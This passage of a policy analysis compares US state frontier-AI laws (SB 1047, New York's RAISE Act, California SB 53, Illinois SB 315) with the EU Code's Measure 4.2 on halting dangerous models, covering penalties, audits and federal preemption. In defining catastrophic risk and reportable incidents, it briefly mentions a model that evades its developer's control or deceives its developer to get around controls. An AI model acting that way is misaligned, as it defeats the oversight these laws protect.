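The June changes also removed annual audits and whistleblower protections, both of which could have helped the attorney general learn of a dangerous model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes both removals to the later amendments, but neither provision was in the text that passed. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that an earlier amendment removed the audits.

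*RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the bill, calls it "centrally a transparency bill", which is fair because the ban was a single sentence in a section on transparency requirements. But if a company broke the ban, the attorney general could have sought an injunction, or a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

### How New York removed it

The bill reached the governor, Kathy Hochul, on 9 December 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*. She proposed replacing its text with a near copy of SB 53, the transparency law that California passed after the veto of SB 1047. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that the new version omitted the ban. AI companies had been urging New York to follow SB 53 more closely.

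The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, won back some of what Hochul had removed, such as a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, but not the ban on deployment. Both presented the result as a victory in City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Gounardes called it the strongest law in the country, which may be true of its reporting rules.

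On 19 December, Hochul signed the bill as it had passed in June, with the ban still in it, because the legislature had promised to amend it in the new year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces part of her memo, in which she welcomes the new transparency and reporting rules. Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (2025) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She was describing the bill as a whole, though the criticism could also apply to the word "unreasonable".

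Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, the 90th day after it became law. New York's ban may therefore have been in force for about a week, unless the amendments changed the starting date retroactively. This is unlikely to have mattered in practice, because everyone involved knew the ban was about to be removed.

The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original article and replaced it with disclosure duties. The closest replacement for the ban requires developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they review their safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model. This is a requirement to describe a procedure, though City & State New York described the ban's replacement as a warning in the company's safety plan.

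The amended law still forbids deployment, but only when a large developer hasn't filed a disclosure statement or paid its share of the regulator's costs. This prohibition doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is.

According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the amendments also removed the requirements that an attack be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and that those activities be a "substantial factor". New York therefore broadened its view of when a developer contributes to a catastrophe while it stopped prohibiting releases that might lead to one.

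### Bills in other states

A bill in Minnesota copied the ban. Bills in Michigan and Illinois left it out but would have let a court intervene in an emergency.

| Bill | Ban on deployment | Who decides which risks are too high | When a court could order a halt | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota HF 4532 | Yes | A court | After a violation | House committee, 23 March 2026 |
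| Michigan HB 4668 | No | The developer | After a violation, or if a critical risk is imminent | House committee, 19 March 2026 |
| Illinois HB 3506 | No | The developer | After a violation, or if there is an imminent threat of catastrophic harm | Introduced |

The bills may have moved since then, but time is short, because bills that haven't passed lapse when the 2025–2026 legislatures end.

Minnesota's bill seems much broader than New York's. According to the machine-written summary in track.mn's *HF4532*, it would apply to anyone who has trained at least one AI model, and a critical harm could involve as few as 25 people or $1 million in damage. People harmed by a violation could also sue the developer directly. If the summary is right, the bill would cover a small company whose model helped to commit a moderately large fraud. An imprecise test is much harder to defend for harms of that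 size than for catastrophes.

Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) is the closest of these bills to the Code. It would require each large developer to write and follow a protocol that set the thresholds at which it considered a critical risk intolerable, gave any justification for them and explained what it would do if a model passed one. The attorney general could also seek an injunction if the developer's activities presented an "imminent critical risk", even if it had followed its protocol perfectly. The EU similarly combines the company's own decision under Measure 4.2 with the Commission's intervention under Article 93.

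The Mackinac Center's *AI bills in Michigan House follow heavy handed and punitive regulatory approach* predicts that such rules would drive AI development out of the state, probably to China or other Asian economies. This is a reasonable worry when a single state acts alone, but it is weaker here because the bill defines large developers by their spending on computing power, not by where they are based. A company that moved its researchers elsewhere wouldn't necessarily escape its obligations if it still sold the model in Michigan.

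Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (HB 3506) takes much the same approach as Michigan's bill. It also lists factors for deciding whether a developer took reasonable care, including whether the benefit to society outweighed the risk. Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead shield a developer from liability for critical harms if it met certain conditions, such as publishing a safety protocol, and had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly.

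### The argument over "unreasonable risk"

Critics of the test say that "unreasonable" is too vague, since a developer can't know before a release whether a court will later agree with its judgement. Neither SB 1047 nor the RAISE Act gave developers a way to get an advance ruling. A cautious company might delay a model that was safe enough, while a less cautious one might release a more dangerous model and rely on its lawyers to defend the decision.

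Supporters answer that courts already use this standard. Negligence law, which covers most accidents, requires people to avoid creating unreasonable risks for others, but it doesn't give drivers or factory owners a complete list of which risks are unreasonable. American judges sometimes explain the idea with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, which says that a person should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm.

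The formula gives "unreasonable" a fairly clear meaning, but applying it requires numbers. Suppose a better safeguard would cost a developer $20 million, including the cost of delaying release, and the disaster it guards against would cause $10 billion in damage. If the safeguard lowers the probability of the disaster by 1 percentage point, it prevents an expected $100 million in damage, so releasing the model without it is unreasonable. If it lowers the probability by only 0.01 percentage points, it prevents an expected $1 million in damage, so releasing the model without it is reasonable.

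The answer changes at 1 in 500. Experts could easily disagree by more than that about a kind of attack that has never happened. So the critics are right that the result would be hard to predict, though most of the uncertainty comes from the evidence about AI rather than the legal standard. The Code's word "acceptable" has the same problem, which measurable tiers reduce but don't remove.

The comparison with negligence is also limited because negligence cases are usually about harm that has already happened. The court can examine what went wrong, often with the help of many similar cases. Under these bills, a court might have had to judge a model that had not harmed anyone.

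The bans also differed from negligence because they depended on how dangerous the model was, not how careful the developer had been. SB 1047 listed factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, such as how its safety protocol compared with those of similar developers. But the list applied to the bill's other duties, and the ban didn't mention care. A developer that tested its model thoroughly but missed a catastrophic flaw might therefore have met its duty of care and still broken the ban.

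Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) goes further by listing the RAISE Act's ban under "Strict Liability", meaning responsibility that doesn't depend on fault. The label is partly right because the ban didn't require the developer to have known about the danger or been careless. But strict liability normally applies however sensible the activity was, whereas the ban covered only unreasonable risks, and a court can hardly call a risk unreasonable without asking whether it was worth taking. A court might also have judged the risk by what the developer could have known at the time, which would have made the ban much more like negligence.

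The critics' other main objection is that the test makes the developer of a general tool responsible for what its users do. A language model can help with millions of tasks, and its developer can't foresee all of them. This objection would be strong against a law about ordinary crimes, but it is weaker against bills limited to catastrophes, since developers already test whether their models can help with biological weapons and large cyberattacks. SB 1047 also excluded harms to which the model hadn't materially contributed, and the RAISE Act's rule on "probable" consequences protected developers even more. The objection is strongest for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't watch for misuse or stop it.

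### A court's standard and a company's criteria

The bans and Measure 4.2 fail in different ways.

| | SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed | Measure 4.2 of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides how much risk is too much | A court | The company, which must justify its criteria |
| If tests are inconclusive | The attorney general has to prove that the risk is unreasonable | The company may not proceed |
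| Training | Not covered by the ban | Covered |
| The company's own use | Covered, except for purposes such as evaluation | Disputed for models that never reach the market |
| Benefits of the model | A court could probably weigh them | Little basis for considering them |

A court is better able to deal with lenient criteria. In the earlier invented example, safeguards that blocked 88% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack would pass if the provider required only 80%. Under SB 1047, setting that threshold in its protocol would not have protected the provider, because the attorney general could still have argued that blocking 88% left an unreasonable risk of a catastrophic attack on critical infrastructure.

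When nobody knows how dangerous a model is, Measure 4.2 works better than the state bans would have, because it requires a signatory to wait. Under the bans, the company could have released the model, and the attorney general would normally have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. Contradictory evaluations would have made that difficult. The newest and least understood models would have been the hardest to keep off the market, because they are the most likely to produce confusing results.

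The bills and the Code could also lead to different results because they treat benefits differently. A company might argue in court that its model makes the world safer by finding so many software flaws, even though criminals will use it too. The Code's drafters removed a similar argument from their first draft.

The EU's closest equivalent to the state bans is the Commission's power under Article 93, which it can use without a judge's prior approval. An American attorney general would have had to go to court, which is slower but protects companies better against a regulator's mistakes. SB 1047's detailed duties would at least have given the attorney general documents to use in court, including a senior executive's signed statement on the harms the model might cause, due within 30 days of release.

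## What enacted state laws require instead of a halt

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most advanced AI models, but none of them requires a developer to stop training a model, withhold it or withdraw it because it is too dangerous. The laws require large developers to publish a document explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and to follow it. A state can therefore penalise a developer that commits in its document to stopping and then breaks that commitment, but no state requires the document to include one.

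### The closest provisions to a halt

Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper expected SB 53 to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. The subject that comes closest to a halt is "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively internally.

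A developer must review its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but the law doesn't specify what the review must find for the release to go ahead. A framework under which the chief executive reads the test results and makes a commercial decision would probably satisfy this requirement.

The legislators seem to have known that disclosure wouldn't be enough. They wrote in the law's findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but they didn't make due care a duty.

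The amended RAISE Act, as printed by the New York State Senate, repeats both the finding and the clause on deployment decisions. It is slightly stricter, since a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses California's wording for the clause.

Illinois also has New York's rule that "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a disclosure statement. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so a developer can file it without describing its model. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

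### What developers have to do

All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime for a human, without meaningful human oversight; or
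- evade the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack that a criminal directs step by step therefore doesn't count, however much damage it does. Large-scale manipulation isn't on the list either. The Code requires every signatory to assess both risks.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
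| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Public report on a new model | By the time of deployment | Same | Same |
| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened | Same as New York |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
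| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

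The penalties in the table apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold must still publish a basic report and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the laws set no comparable penalty if it fails to comply.

A large developer's report on a new model must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer can remove trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

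The rules on incidents rarely apply before a model has hurt someone. For example, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. If an ordinary test shows that an unreleased model is too dangerous, the developer doesn't have to file an incident report.

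The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 may not have qualified either. It caused no known deaths or injuries, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. OpenAI would probably have had to report it in California only if its agents had deceived the company in the way the law describes.

Unlike the Code, the state laws require a large developer to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, normally every three months. The AI Office usually receives a report only when a model reaches the market, so California could learn of a dangerous internal model that the Office doesn't know about.

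### Audits and certification

Annual audits are the main difference between Illinois's law and the other two, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audits begin in 2028, a year after the law takes effect.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the rules on frameworks, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor can see unredacted documents, must have no financial interest in the company, and must explain any material departure from the rules. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends one to the state.

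An auditor could discover that a company released a model after promising not to. But the law doesn't require the auditor to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and an annual audit could come many months after the release.

In September 2026, Newsom signed two more California bills on outside checks of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, so a developer could still have sold a model that failed. Unless the bills changed a great deal before they passed, neither requires a halt.

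### When a state can enforce a promise to stop

Suppose a developer's framework bars the release of a model that can give expert-level help with biological weapons unless the model's safeguards block at least 95% of expert testers' attempts to get that help. If the developer releases the model with safeguards that block only 88%, it has failed to comply with its own framework, which is grounds for a penalty under all three laws.

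The attorney general would only have to show that the company had promised 95%, not that the model was dangerous or that 88% was unreasonably low. In this respect, a clear promise is easier to enforce than SB 1047's ban would have been.

The state laws can therefore make previously voluntary promises legally enforceable. For example, if OpenAI relies on its Preparedness Framework to comply with SB 53, California could penalise it for breaking the framework's rule on halting development at the Critical level.

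If a company complied with SB 53 by adopting METR's example framework, which contains nearly the same rule as the Code's Measure 4.2, the state's attorney general could enforce that rule. This gives companies another reason to keep a separate document for the EU.

The $1 million penalty is a weak deterrent, though. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns that much in about 26 minutes, and the AI Act's maximum fine for a company of that size is several hundred times larger.

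The laws don't say how to count violations, so the penalty could be much larger if a court treated each day on the market as a separate violation. The penalty for 90 days would then be up to $90 million in California and up to $268 million in New York or Illinois. But the attorney general would have to persuade a court that one decision to release a model was 90 violations.

### How a developer can avoid the promise

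A developer can avoid this liability by not promising to stop. The laws require it to describe its thresholds and how it applies safeguards, but it can set a threshold that triggers more testing instead of a delay. It can also use vague language, such as writing that it "will consider" delaying a release, in which case it has probably complied once it has considered a delay, even if it decides against one.

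The Code creates a similar incentive to promise little, but a signatory with lenient criteria must still comply with Article 55, and the Commission may request that it withdraw its model. The state laws put no comparable limit on a developer with a weak framework.

A company can also keep its more ambitious promises in a document other than its compliance framework. Anthropic's framework for California is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so removing the promise to pause from that policy didn't necessarily change what California could enforce. But SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a company's other safety policies could arguably fit that description.

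A company that has already promised to stop can change that promise. It must publish the new framework and a justification "within 30 days" of a material change, but the laws set no standard for the justification and don't require anyone's approval. A company could therefore justify the change by saying that its competitors had made the old threshold impractical.

It is less clear whether the company can rely on the new framework before publishing it. On a literal reading, the company could change its framework on Monday, release the model on Tuesday, and publish both the change and the justification four weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the company must comply with its published framework, which on Tuesday was still the old one. This seems the better interpretation, because the public can't check a company's conduct against a document it hasn't seen. The company can avoid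 the dispute by publishing the new framework on Monday.

The ban on false or misleading statements makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly. A company can't tell the public that it followed its old framework if it used a new one, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. California and Illinois also protect employees who work on these risks and report a violation to the attorney general. New York's final law omits those protections, according to MultiState.

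### Injunctions under other laws

An injunction against selling a model would matter far more to a large company than a $1 million penalty. SB 53 mentions injunctions only as a way to protect whistleblowers, and the New York and Illinois laws don't expressly authorize their attorneys general to seek one against a dangerous model.

But all three laws preserve remedies under existing law. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop unlawful business practices, including breaches of other statutes, even when a company is only proposing them. The attorney general could go to court before a launch and argue that releasing a model in breach of the company's framework is one of these practices.

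The developer would reply that the legislators deliberately left out the power to stop releases. They had included it in SB 1047, while SB 53 provides for injunctions only to protect employees. The attorney general's argument seems slightly stronger, since SB 53 expressly preserves other remedies, but it appears untested.

New York and Illinois have consumer protection laws that allow injunctions against deceptive practices. The New York Insurance Association's *Bills on the Move* (2026) lists a measure that expands the New York attorney general's powers over unfair, deceptive and abusive practices. Breaking a published safety promise could count as deceptive if customers had relied on the promise.

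Such a case would be much easier if the company had promised to stop. The court could then order it to keep that promise. Without one, the attorney general would have to argue that selling the model was unfair or otherwise unlawful, which raises the same difficult questions as the ban on unreasonable risk.

### A risk found two weeks before launch

Suppose a large developer plans to launch a model worldwide on 15 March 2028, when all the duties in the three state laws should apply. On 1 March, it finds that the safeguards don't reliably stop the model from giving expert-level help with biological weapons, and concludes that the risk is unacceptable.

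| | If its framework promises to stop | If its framework doesn't promise to stop |
|---|---|---|
| The Code | It may not launch in the EU | It may not launch in the EU |
| California | It can launch only by breaking or changing the promise; a breach could cost up to $1 million | It may launch if it publishes the required report |
| New York | As in California, with up to $3 million for a later violation | As in California |
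| Illinois | As in New York, and the next audit should describe the breach | As in California, with an audit of whether it followed its framework |

To launch in the EU on schedule, the company could try to loosen its acceptance criteria, but it would have to justify the change to the AI Office.

In the three states, a company that had promised to stop could publish a weaker framework and a short justification on 2 March and still launch on schedule. If the more permissive reading of the 30-day rule is right, the company could change its framework on 1 March and wait until 31 March to publish the change, 16 days after the launch.

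Whatever its framework says, the company would have to summarise the result of its assessment in its public report. It could admit that the model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, release it anyway, and still comply with the state laws. Few companies would want to publish that, and if someone used the model in an attack, the victims could use the report as evidence in a negligence case. Disclosure may therefore prevent some releases that the laws permit. It is less likely to do so if the company can persuade itself that the finding was ambiguous, or if it removes the most alarming details, citing public safety.

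Unlike Measure 4.2, the state laws don't require the company to improve the safeguards or test them again if it cancels the launch. Its employees could keep using the model, though the company would have to include any assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use in its next summary for the state.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding these statutes. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the administration's attempts to limit state AI laws by other means. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override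 conflicting state laws like Colorado's AI Act.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, but political pressure can help stop a bill. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate majority that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back. The letter suggests that even a state bill focused on disclosure can meet strong federal opposition.

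In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In July, they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting.

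Those three areas cover most of what California, New York and Illinois require. It is unclear whether "new" would spare existing laws. Read literally, the bill might also leave a state freer to ban a dangerous release than to require a report on it, because a ban doesn't clearly fall within any of the three areas. A court might well read the clause more broadly to avoid that odd result.

On 19 November, Trahan proposed a different approach, in which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep or pass stricter rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full revised text was not yet public.

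The November elections make Trahan's version more likely than the original. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers, with 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto a bill that passes.

California and New York can let developers meet state incident reporting duties by following equivalent federal rules. Illinois can accept federal compliance in place of compliance with its whole law, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits.

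None of the three laws accepts compliance with the Code as a substitute, so a company that signs the Code and follows Measure 4.2 must still meet each state's requirements separately. Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would treat a developer as meeting certain requirements if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*).
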